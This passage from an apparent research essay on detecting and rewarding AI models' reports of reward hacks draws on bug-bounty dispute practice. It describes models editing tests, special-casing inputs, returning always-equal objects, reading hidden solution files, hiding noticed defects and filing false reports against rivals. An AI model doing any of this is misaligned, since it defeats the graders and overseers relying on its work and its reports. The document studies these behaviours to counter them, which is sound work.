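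GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It did so by editing the tests, recognising the test inputs, counting calls to a function and changing the answer accordingly, or returning an object that compares as equal to anything. LLM judges caught 42–65% of the cheating in passing attempts at these SWE-bench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. So at least one model often reports a broken task instead of exploiting it when given the option.

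The method depends on the tasks being impossible. Because a language model wrote the changes, Zhong and colleagues ran the tests for each altered SWE-bench task on the reference solution and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They removed the tasks where at least one passed, which were 8.8% of those with an altered answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They couldn't do this for the contest problems, which had no standard solutions.

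A developer can alter tests in the same way to run the impossible-task check suggested earlier for general exploits. Suppose the developer changes the Roman numeral grader to expect "VIIII" for 9, so that a correct converter fails. An exploit that replaces the test file still passes, but the four-entry table fails because it contains "IX". To test the table this way, the developer would have to let the reporter see the new test and write a new table. Any new table that passed would have to contain a wrong answer.

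In the cases so far, the developer made the task impossible on purpose. A model may also report that a task was impossible to begin with, and then somebody has to prove it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this for tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. One AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether the intended behaviour would fail a test. If it would, any solution that follows the description must fail too.

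On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately altered tests, the system proved up to 51.1% of the contradictions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks and reached no conclusion on 34.9%. A panel of LLM judges wrongly cleared 39.8%. The system also reported a contradiction in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks.

These rates imply that the system found about 57% of the contradictions. If 100 tasks in a collection of 1,000 were contradictory, it would find 57 of them and wrongly report about 54 of the other 900, so only about half of its reports would be right. Some of those 54 apparent errors might be real contradictions, because OpenAI found many flawed tests in supposedly clean tasks.

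The proof is reliable only if the translation into Lean represents the task faithfully, as it did in 52 of the 60 proofs that Biyani and Dvijotham examined by hand. The method also covers only tasks about the values that a program takes in and returns. It couldn't have shown that OpenAI's agent had no legitimate way to set the time on a social media post, because that depended on what the interface allowed.

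### Correct answers from forbidden sources

None of these methods helps with the copied software library, because its answers are all correct. The developer needs evidence of where those answers came from.

One way to prepare can be to plant a flaw and watch whether a model uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games such as Wordle with access to a set of files. One file might contain the solution, the game's source code with a bug in it, or an opponent's instructions. For each planted hack, a fixed rule checks every action and returns 1 if the action uses the hack and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret anything. The 12 models read the hidden solution in an average of 12.7% of three-game sequences and used the planted bug in an average of 34.8%.

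Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same with 89 practical terminal tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called `admin` and logged every attempt to open them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of the files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% when the instructions included a general warning against unintended solutions, and to zero when they forbade opening solution or test files.

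Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe their method as "sound but not complete". Each entry in the log corresponds to a real access, but the log can't record a hack that nobody planted. Even for known hacks, results on one test poorly predict results on another. Four of the 2026 models they studied cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's.

Accessing a file isn't always a violation, either. According to the paper, a note in the `admin` folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note's text, printed in the appendix, only explains what the files are for. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had done so and offered to start again without them. Judged by the log alone, this run would count as a hack. A developer who wants to reject work for accessing certain files should state in the task that those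 files are off limits.

Some reports are very easy to check when the rule is clear. In response to one of the 2026 bounty proposals, someone suggested having models report that they hold data or permissions they shouldn't have, which a simple program can verify without a judge. For example, the developer could put a long random string in a file that the model has no permission to read, and generate a new string for every attempt. If a report contains the right string, the model must have had access to the file's contents, because it could not have guessed the string or remembered it from an earlier attempt.

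For the library task, the developer could put such a string in a comment in the original code. An agent that rebuilt the library from its inputs and outputs would never see the comment, but a straightforward copy would include it. An agent that copied the code could delete the comment before submitting, so a log of which files it opened would be stronger evidence.

The string, like the flag in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, proves only that the model has it. The model might have found it in an error message it was allowed to read. That leak would still be worth fixing, but it wouldn't show that the model had broken a rule.

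The table shows which methods would establish whether the task was done in three of the hacks discussed so far. The middle column assumes that the reporter has paired the replaced test file with a plainly wrong solution.

| Method | Four-entry table | Replaced test file | Copied library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes or extra tests, run where the exploit can't alter them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same exploit on an impossible version of the task | Only with a new table | Yes | No |
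| Spoiled reference outputs | Yes, even without a report | No | No |
| A log of forbidden reads and writes | No, unless the model read hidden tests | Yes | Yes |

A developer could ask the reporter which kind of hack it has found and choose the check accordingly. Probes are the natural default for wrong answers and need only a reference solution and a single input. To check a right answer obtained in the wrong way, the developer must have written the rule and started the log before the attempt began.

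## Settling disputes about validity and severity

A researcher and a vendor can both watch an exploit work and still disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw and, if it is, how serious it is. The payment usually depends on both answers. Running the exploit again won't settle the disagreement, because it only shows what the software does.

### Flaw or intended behaviour?

Elastic accepts reports that a single crafted request can crash its software, but not reports that thousands of simultaneous requests can overwhelm it, even though either attack would take the service down. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports it receives describe a flood of requests. Elastic also rejects reports that its open-source products reveal source code or version numbers, which anyone can look up.

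Missing safeguards are harder to classify. A website can mark its login cookie so that scripts on the page can't read it. Leaving out the mark makes a cross-site scripting attack more useful, but doesn't let an attacker in by itself. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 99 people who score vulnerabilities for a living to rate a router with this omission. About 7% gave it a severity of zero, and the other ratings varied more than for any other flaw in the study. Some respondents argued that a missing safeguard isn't a vulnerability at all. One respondent, who thought the calculated score was too high, lowered it by falsely entering that an attacker would need physical access.

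Written rules settle some of these arguments in advance. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* apply to every vendor on the platform that hasn't opted out. Under these standards, an app that doesn't check whether it is talking to the real server has a valid flaw, but an attack that works only after the attacker has switched off the app's own protection doesn't count. The vendor can still accept the risk of a valid flaw and leave it unfixed, whatever its score.

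### How one answer changes a CVSS score

Version 3.1 of CVSS rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four concern how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. Three concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, covers whether the harm spreads beyond the component that has the flaw.

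Each answer has a numerical value. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the formula. If the scope is unchanged and the flaw does some harm, it is:

```text
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality)
                           × (1 − integrity)
                           × (1 − availability))

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity
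                      × privileges required × user interaction

score          = impact + exploitability,
                 up to 10, rounded up to one decimal place
```

Suppose anyone who signs up for a free account at an online shop can read every other customer's invoices. The only harm is to confidentiality, and it is high (0.56), so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77) and needs no action from another user (0.85).

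The vendor and the researcher agree on all of this except the privileges required. The vendor rates them "low" because the attacker needs an account, while the researcher rates them "none" because anyone can create one.

| Privileges required | Value | Exploitability | Total before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 2.835 | 6.430 | 6.5, medium |
| None | 0.85 | 3.887 | 7.482 | 7.5, high |

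Wixey's *Prioritizing patching* works through the 7.5 calculation for a real vulnerability with the same eight answers. High severity starts at 7.0, so changing one answer moves the invoice flaw into a different category and probably a different payment range. HackerOne's standards set the privileges to "none" whenever people can sign themselves up and need no further permission, which supports the researcher's position here.

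If each invoice's address contains a long random ID, the CVSS attack complexity becomes "high" (a weight of 0.44) and the score falls from 7.5 to 5.9, which favours the vendor. The researcher can restore the 7.5 by demonstrating a reliable way to obtain the IDs, such as another page that leaks them.

Version 4 of CVSS dropped the scope metric and replaced the scoring formula with a table based on expert rankings. People still have to choose a value for each metric, and disagreements start with those choices.

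### How much scorers disagree

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, who averaged 6.5 years of experience with it. Each scored four flaws from short written descriptions. The table compares their answers on three CVSS metrics with the answers the official guidance supports.

| Flaw | Metric | Official answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | About 60% |
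| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack vector | Network | About 70% |
| Script that runs when the victim follows a crafted link | User interaction | Required | 76% |
| Script saved on a page that runs for every visitor | User interaction | Required | 58% |
| Both script flaws | Scope | Changed | About 40% |
| Both PDF flaws and a database flaw | Scope | Unchanged | About 60% |

The official answers for the PDF flaws differ only on attack vector, which is why Acrobat's flaw scores 7.8 and Chrome's scores 8.8. The saved script is the same kind of flaw as the profile-page example. The guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, but many respondents thought the flaw needed none because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to click. On scope, about 60% chose "unchanged" for every flaw, whether or not that was correct, so their answers hardly depended on the flaw.

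Respondents also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68% gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 ratings, 51 changed.

Years of experience made no measurable difference to how well respondents scored. Those who consulted the CVSS documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of respondents had never read it. On one question, only 38% knew that the availability metric concerns whether a system works, not whether its data still exists. Under HackerOne's standards, if an attacker can delete data but the application keeps running, the harm is to integrity.

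These rates probably overstate everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had called difficult, and evaluators at work usually know more about a flaw than a short description contains. An average of ten people also take part in each workplace evaluation.

Outsiders may know less than the survey's respondents did. In late 2024, curl rated one of its vulnerabilities as low severity, and CISA then gave it a score of 9.1 (critical), according to heise's *Vulnerability assessment*. Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, blames a process in which people with little time and no real understanding of each flaw score an endless stream of them. In an earlier case described on Stenberg's blog, NVD lowered a curl flaw's score to 7.2 after a complaint. Stenberg still considered that too high and disputed two more of the answers used to calculate it.

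### Scoring before reading the claimed severity

The researcher who reports a flaw is often the first to propose a severity. Elastic warns that labeling a flaw critical in a report primes the analyst to see it as critical. Common mistakes are underestimating the privileges an attacker needs and scoring the worst imaginable harm instead of the likely harm.

Elastic's second AI reviewer therefore calculates its own CVSS score before it sees the first one. It then checks whether the first analysis borrowed the researcher's wording, and treats a score that matches the researcher's claimed severity as suspect. But the second reviewer also starts from the researcher's report, so its own score can still be influenced by the researcher, though not by the first analysis.

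A vendor could have the analyst record a score from only the steps and the observed result, before revealing the researcher's proposed severity and description of impact. The analyst should then read the researcher's argument, since the researcher may have noticed something the analyst missed, and explain any change to the score. Comparing the scores from before and after would show the vendor how much the framing matters.

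### Mediation and the vendor's final word

A researcher who disagrees with a decision can reply on the report with more evidence. GitLab's support staff won't give a second opinion. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells them to send the researcher back to the original discussion or to HackerOne's mediation service.

HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* describes a process in which the researcher explains the disagreement, points to the relevant rule or a similar report with a different outcome, and says what they want. HackerOne asks the vendor to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the evidence and decides how hard to press the vendor. It won't mediate if the report closed more than three months ago or if the researcher's "signal", a measure of the quality of their past reports,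 isn't above zero. A newcomer whose first report was wrongly closed as not applicable would presumably be excluded, because the closure lowers their signal.

HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* explains that the company's mediators are former security analysts, who can either ask the triage team to correct a report or recommend that the vendor reconsider. Platforms can usually only make recommendations. Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, has one of its triagers assess technical disputes and sends the result to both sides, but according to its *Mediation* page, the project always has the final decision. If HackerOne believes that a vendor has treated a researcher wrongly, it can pay the researcher from its own Make It Right Fund, at its discretion.

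Researchers have complained that bug bounty platforms settle disputes badly. HackerOne told TechTarget in 2022 that it had ruled for the researcher in 74% of valid mediation requests that year, and at the same rate in 2021. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because HackerOne decides which requests are valid and says that most mediations start when a vendor misses a promised response time. Those cases are easy to decide in the researcher's favor, so the figure is little evidence of how HackerOne handles technical disputes. HackerOne admitted in *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702* that it needed to respond faster and be more open about its success rates.

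Ellis thinks some of the anger at triagers is justified but that much of it comes from a mistaken belief that triage is easy. Still, vendors and platforms have a conflict of interest, because the vendor pays for every report it accepts and the platform earns its money from vendors. Researchers have some leverage because they can take their work elsewhere, and HackerOne tells vendors that good researchers prefer programs with few mediations.

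### Reviewing 169 disputed patches

Similar disputes arise over reward hacks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 169 SWE-smith patches differed from the reference on a case described in the task, and AI models judged which of them were wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each patch against fixed criteria, using the task description, both patches and the test results. It classified 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. Many harmless patches differed only in the order or format of their output, or in random choices. The wrong ones included a program that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

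A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reviewed the patches without seeing the first verdicts. The table counts "harmless" and "unclear" together.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| First reviewer: not wrong | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 88 | 81 | 169 |

The reviewers agreed on 133 patches, or 79%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first called 35.5% of the patches wrong and the second 52.1%. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 49% of patches:

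(0.355 × 0.521) + (0.645 × 0.479) ≈ 0.494

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two reviewers achieve. It is 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (0.787 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) ≈ 0.58

People usually describe this as moderate agreement. The second reviewer was stricter in 32 of the 36 disagreements, so the models seem to have disagreed mainly about how bad a difference had to be to count as wrong. More precise criteria might have resolved many of these cases.

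The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts has a large effect on the result. Of the 873 patches that the audit tested, 6.4% counted as wrong if both reviewers had to agree and 10.5% if either verdict was enough. The rule mattered less on the R2E-Gym training data, where the first reviewer called 26 of 81 differing patches wrong and the second confirmed 25 of them.

A third reviewer, another copy of Opus 5.5, looked at 40 of the 169 patches. It agreed with the first reviewer on 90% and with the second on 88%. Whenever the first reviewer called a patch wrong, the other two did too. This suggests the verdicts are consistent, but agreement measures such as kappa can't show that they are correct. All the reviewers were Claude models and could share the same blind spots, and no person labelled any of the patches.

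### How serious is a reward hack?

A developer can measure part of a reward hack's severity, rather than estimate it, by counting the tasks on which the exploit works and checking how many past attempts used something similar. The audit did this for eight DeepSWE tasks after finding wrong solutions that had passed. It wrote new tests for those tasks and ran them on all 437 passing submissions from the public leaderboard. The tests rejected 31, or about 7%, but nobody reviewed 19 of these to confirm they were wrong.

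Counting how often models use a hack doesn't fully settle its severity, because a hack that is rare today may become common once training rewards it. Replacing the test file also seems a worse habit for a model to learn than hard-coding four Roman numerals, even if both earn the same reward equally often. The developer should at least decide how to weigh these factors before seeing the model's own description of the hack, just as an analyst should score a flaw before reading its claimed severity.

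### When no rerun can decide

Suppose the Roman numeral task had asked for a function that "converts whole numbers to Roman numerals", without giving a range. A model reports that the grader gives full reward to a converter that stops working at 2,000. One reviewer calls the converter incomplete, and another answers that the task never asked for larger numbers. Running the converter again won't settle their disagreement, because it will produce the same outputs.

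The audit contains a real case of this kind. A function for comparing version numbers failed on "1.14dev". One patch removed "dev" from the end of the version number, which fixed that input, but the function still failed on "1.14rc1". The reference solution handled both. The reviewer called the patch borderline.

Open-ended tasks also have many valid solutions, so a difference from the reference solution proves less. In the R2E-Gym data, 59% of patches differed from the reference only on cases outside the task description, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. The reference solutions in R2E-Gym are real features that programmers added to their projects, which can reasonably be built in many ways, while those in SWE-smith mostly undo a small planted bug.

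Some tasks, such as writing a summary or an essay, have no reference solution or tests. A reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or an LLM judge scores the answer instead, and there may be no fact that makes the score wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, warns that using models to evaluate models can add uncertainty if nobody checks the scores against human judgment or success on the task itself.

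A developer can still test some reports about such graders. If a model claims that the judge gives high marks to any summary ending with "this covers every key point", the developer can take a summary of the wrong article and score it with and without that sentence. A jump from 2 to 9 out of 10 would leave little to dispute. A claim that the judge prefers long answers is harder to test, because a longer answer may be better. The developer could show people pairs of short and long answers without the judge's scores and ask which they prefer. If the judge strongly prefers the long ones and people don't, the report is probably right.

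Partial shortcuts cause trouble because they achieve some of what the task intended. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a broken online service. An agent might get the service running again by deleting all the waiting jobs or giving every program excessive permissions. After the agent finishes, the grader therefore measures speed and errors while new traffic arrives. It also restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again, and checks that the data is intact and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent passes only if it meets every condition, and no LLM judge is involved.

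This replaces much of the argument about what counts as a proper repair with measurements, but it takes a lot of work. Fu and colleagues had people build every task and used AI agents to look for ways to cheat. Even so, they don't grade whether the agent correctly identifies the cause of a fault, because automatic checks of the wording proved too brittle and the alternative was subjective grading.

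As with an edited testing script, the developer can sometimes avoid the argument by asking the reporter for a plainly wrong submission that still passes. Somebody might call the converter without the 400 step a good attempt, but nobody would say that of the four-entry table, which exploits the same gap in the tests. If the reporter can't produce one, the gap may be too small to matter much.

### Ways to settle unclear reports

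The developer can write down what each task is for before any reports arrive. For the Roman numeral task, it might write: "The function must be right for every whole number from 1 to 3999. Any method is acceptable, including a table, but the model must not read or change the tests." These two sentences would settle the status of the four-entry table, the full table and the converter without the 400 step.

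Experience with bug bounties supports this. HackerOne tells vendors that repeated disputes on one subject may mean their guidelines are unclear. For the Acrobat flaw in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, the guidance was spread across several documents and hard to reconcile. It therefore seems sensible to keep the statement short and include it in every reviewer's instructions. Task authors won't foresee every shortcut, but they can add a sentence to the statement after each dispute.

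When several reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts, their disagreements show the developer which cases are doubtful. In the audit, the two models disagreed on 36 of the 169 patches. If a person needed 15 minutes per patch, reviewing only those 36 would take 9 hours, instead of the 42 hours needed for all 169. The person should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed, since both models may have made the same mistake. Models from different developers would probably share fewer mistakes than models from the same family.

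An independent arbiter addresses a conflict of interest. Ellis describes Microsoft as simultaneously vendor, triager, fixer and payer, and the developer of a training environment would be in the same position. The developer has less reason than a vendor to reject valid reports to save money, because a bounty given as reward costs it almost nothing. But accepting a report may delay a training run or embarrass the team that built the environment. A model also has less leverage than a human researcher, because it can't take its reports to another company and can't appeal unless the developer gives it a way.

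The arbiter should come from outside the team that built the environment and should review a sample of rejected reports without waiting for a complaint. If the arbiter's decisions about the reward were binding, the arbiter would have more power than most platform mediators have. The developer could still decide whether to repair the grader, just as a vendor can accept the risk of a valid flaw. If the developer plans to retire a task next week, a repair may be pointless, but the model had no way of knowing that, and its report was still correct.

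For cases that remain unclear, the developer could give a reduced reward. HackerOne's standards allow something similar when a report adds a little to what the vendor already knows about a problem. Suppose a valid report earns a reward of 1.5, an honest solution earns 1, and experience suggests that a third of unclear reports are valid. Giving 0.5 to every unclear report would produce the same total reward as giving 1.5 to only the valid ones, and the developer wouldn't have to work out which those are. It would also give a model some reason to report a doubtful case.

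However, a model that solves a task only 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.3 by trying, so it would do better by filing a vague report for the reduced reward of 0.5. The developer should therefore give the reduced reward only if the exploit works and the reviewers can't agree on what the task required. In that case, the developer at least learns of an ambiguity and can remove it by rewriting the task.

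## Guarding against false reports when the reporter is an AI

Rewarding a model for reports gives it a reason to send false ones. Spam has already overwhelmed some bug bounty programs, and training adds a further problem because it makes the model do more of whatever is rewarded. Most of the evidence on what models report comes from experiments that didn't reward them for reporting.

### What models report without payment

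In the experiment with defective graders described earlier, Gomez also measured whether being able to report a defect made models cheat less. The eight models attempted each of the nine problems five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. In the first condition, the models had only the problem, some tests and the usual coding tools. In the other three, they also had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, a written policy against reward hacking, or both.

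| What the models received | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining hacks. The models didn't file reports instead of trying to solve the problems, since they solved 52.5% with the tool and policy and 50.6% without them. Only two of the 154 runs with a report also contained a hack.

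Gomez counts any edit to the test files as a hack, even if the solution is correct. Excluding edits that came with a correct solution, hacking still fell from 15.3% to 3.6%.

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect, but this is little evidence about false reports, because all nine problems had a defect. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound graders, but without the reporting tool. According to an appendix, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no known defect. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where every problem run with the tool has a defect and all 43 of that model's reports count as accurate.

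The instructions also favoured reporting, which they called "always preferable to gaming the tests". The version with the policy required models to report any conflict between the task and the policy. Finally, the models were not in training and earned no reward for a report, so they had no incentive to invent a defect.

There is some indirect evidence that models also flag sound tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, o3's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 49% to 12%. GPT-5's rate fell similarly, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly. Flagging a task ended the attempt, so some of that loss presumably came from models flagging tasks they could have solved.

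Without a special channel, models often notice a defect and don't mention it. Across all 1,800 of Gomez's runs, including a fifth condition with only a short instruction not to hack, models raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44.3% of the time and in the submitted answer 11.8% of the time. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 small Python tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the description. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65–86% of runs. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

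Asking a model directly what it did can make it much more likely to disclose a hack. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, collected 55 runs in which Claude models passed an impossible task by writing a special case for the bad test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 52 of these runs and never mentioned the special case while working, mostly because they wrote no visible text. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know, the models admitted the special case in all 55 runs. However, the wording of the request invited disclosure, and the models faced no penalty for admitting the special case.

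### False reports when reports are paid

OpenAI already rewards models for correctly identifying broken tasks, so developers need to know how accurate the check on these reports must be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are flawed, a model reports all 10,000, and the check accepts every true report and 5% of the false ones. The accepted reports would include 100 true ones and 495 false ones, so only about 17% of them would be true.

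The result depends on both the check and how common flaws are. This table again assumes that the model reports everything and the check accepts every true report.

| Share of tasks with a flaw | True share of accepted reports if the check accepts 5% of false ones | If it accepts 1% | If it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | over 99% |

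The SWE-bench audit described earlier found hacks in 22.4% of its tasks, so a developer may start near the bottom of the table. Each repair moves the developer towards the top. A check that works well in the first month could therefore let through mostly false reports a year later, even if it is no less accurate.

Reporting every task would usually be a bad strategy for the model. If an honest solution earns a reward of 1 and an accepted report earns 1.1, a false report with a 5% chance of acceptance earns 0.055 on average. That is better than an honest attempt only on tasks the model solves less than 5.5% of the time. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,900 sound tasks are that hard for the model, and it reports only those and the 100 flawed ones. The check would accept 150 false reports, and 40% of the accepted reports would be true.

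False reports would then cluster on the hardest tasks, where a developer most needs to know whether the model keeps failing because the task is difficult or because the grader is broken.

A small penalty for rejected reports would remove this incentive. At a 5% chance of acceptance, a false report loses reward on average if the penalty is more than about 0.058. A penalty of 0.06 would be enough, but only while the check rejects 95% of false reports.

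### When reporting pays more than hacking

A model that has found a real flaw can exploit it or report it. Let *a* be the reward for an undetected hack, *b* the payment for an accepted report, *c* the penalty for a rejected one, and *q* the chance that the developer accepts the report. Reporting earns *b* with probability *q* and loses *c* otherwise, so it pays more than hacking if:

```text
q × b − (1 − q) × c > a

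q × (b + c) > a + c

q > (a + c) / (b + c)
```

The February proposal suggests awarding 110% of full marks. With no penalty, *a* is 1, *b* is 1.1 and *c* is 0, so the chance of acceptance must be above 1/1.1, or about 91%. If the check rejected one true report in ten, training would favour the hack.

| Reward for the hack | Payment | Penalty | Chance of acceptance must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 91% |
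| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 45% |

The last row describes a developer who catches half of all hacks and gives the caught ones no reward, so a hack earns 0.5 on average. Catching hacks makes reporting more attractive without increasing the reward for it. The penalty of 0.06 from the earlier example raises the 91% threshold by less than half a percentage point, so a developer could deter careless reports while barely discouraging honest ones.

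Training reinforces whichever response received more reward, so the model doesn't have to do this arithmetic. But a model that never tries the reporting tool will never receive the reward for reporting, however large it is, so the developer has to mention the tool in the instructions and perhaps encourage its use at first.

A higher reward for reports has drawbacks. If a report earns 2 and an honest solution earns 1, the model has good reason to spend its time looking for flaws. The February proposal acknowledges that training models to find and report hacks could also make them better at hacking, a skill that a less honest user might later exploit.

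One reply to the other 2026 proposal suggests a way to avoid the trade-off. The developer waits until the task is over, asks the model for any exploits it knows of, and applies the reward for reporting only to the part of the attempt that contains the report. The report no longer competes with the hack, so *a* is no longer in the formula and reporting is worthwhile whenever *q* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). With a penalty equal to the reward, that threshold is 50%. The developer can use this larger penalty because it no longer pushes the model back towards hacking.

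The developer still has to decide what to do with the first part of the attempt, where the model may have used the exploit. The reply advises against punishing that part, because the model might then learn to hide the next exploit. It also raises concerns that rewarding that part as usual could leave the model with a tendency to hack, and that leaving it out of training would give a model that has noticed an exploit no reason to do the task. Ghosh's results are encouraging for this design because his models disclosed their special cases when asked at the end, but nobody was paying them or training them on their answers.

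### Environments that are known to be sound or flawed

The February proposal would include some environments that the developer believes are sound because models trained to hack have failed to break them. Any report about one of these would count against the reporter. The proposal recommends making some of the tasks especially difficult. This makes sense because a model gains most from a false report when it can't solve the task.

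These environments would provide the measurement missing from Gomez's experiment. Suppose a model files reports in 40 of 2,000 attempts at sound tasks, and the check accepts two of those reports. The model's false report rate is 2%, and the check's false acceptance rate is 5%. If the other tasks are similar, 9,900 sound tasks would produce about 198 false reports, and the check would accept about ten of them.

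But two acceptances out of 40 would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1% or 15%. The developer could get a better estimate by writing several hundred false reports and submitting them to the check. The developer should also keep measuring the rate on the model's own reports, which may become more convincing during training.

The developer could also be wrong about which environments are sound. In the SWE-bench audit, a stronger attacker raised the number of tasks found to be hackable from 11 to about 28 of 49. If the developer automatically penalised reports about "sound" environments, it would punish the model for finding flaws that the developer's best attackers had missed. It should run the exploit first and, if the report is right, reward it and remove the environment from the sound set. In the Roman numeral task, a wrong converter cannot pass a grader that tests all 3,999 numbers,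 but a model might still find a way to tamper with the grader.

Using environments with planted flaws, the developer can measure how often a model stays silent about a real flaw and how often the check rejects a true report. The developer needs the second rate to set the payment. If the check accepts 85 of 100 true reports about planted flaws, *q* is 0.85. With no penalty, the payment has to be above 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so the suggested 1.1 would be too low.

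Under the proposal, a model would earn the normal bonus for reporting a planted flaw. If it passed the task instead, the developer would investigate whether it had used the flaw and, if so, punish the model severely. The model could learn to recognise these traps and behave well only in them. To make that harder, the developer could use a small change that turns any of a large set of sound environments into a flawed one.

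For the Roman numeral task, the developer could use one grader that tests all 3,999 numbers and another that tests only four. A model that reports both as flawed is probably guessing, while one that reports only the second has probably examined the grader. A good result would still leave some doubt about kinds of flaws the developer hadn't thought to plant.

### Limits on repeated false reports

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what agents do when false reports help them. Their agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or shared a fishery, and could report each other for breaking the rules. At first, any report removed the accused agent.

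Some of the agents used models that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. These models were not trained to abuse reports, but they filed many false ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations, where removing any competitor was useful. Their reports were mostly accurate in the fishery, where an agent benefits from removing those who overfish because they deplete the shared stock. Accuracy in one setting is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another with different incentives, and this applies to Gomez's 153 accurate reports too.

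Ye and Steinhardt then compared several ways of handling reports across three simulations and four types of badly behaved agent:

- Checking each report with a small language model improved the results in all 12 combinations. But a rejected report cost the sender nothing, so a dishonest agent could simply try again.
- Removing an agent after one rejected report worked very well against agents that had instructions to abuse the system. It also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose true report the checker had wrongly rejected. In one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.
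- Giving each agent a reputation, with growing penalties for false reports, was the best or second-best method in 11 of the 12 combinations. Reports from agents with low reputations carried less weight, but a false report never removed its sender.

The reputation formula is:

```text
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + ... + f))
```

Here *v* is the number of valid reports, *f* is the number of false ones, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent's reputation starts at 2/3. If *k* is 3, an agent with ten valid reports has a reputation of 0.75 with one false report and 0.21 with five. The growing penalty stops an agent from offsetting its false reports with just enough valid ones.

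A developer would need to change this formula before using it in training, where thousands of attempts share the same model and their reports would all count towards one reputation. Suppose 2% of the model's reports are honest mistakes. Its reputation would be 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.14 after 10,000, although its accuracy hadn't changed. The developer should therefore judge the model on the share of its recent reports that were false, rather than on the total number of false reports, which can only grow.

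The February proposal suggests temporarily withdrawing a model's reporting privileges if it reports too often. This would block true reports as well as false ones. A model that found a real flaw then could not earn anything by reporting it, but could still exploit it.

The proposal has a milder response for occasional mistakes. The developer neither rewards nor punishes the rejected report, and sets the model the same task again without the option to report. Judges who have read the report then inspect the new attempt. If the model passes by using the hack it described, the report was right, and under the proposal the developer would punish the model severely for the hack. It seems reasonable to reward the original report as well, because the developer was wrong to reject it.

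### Several judges and human confirmation

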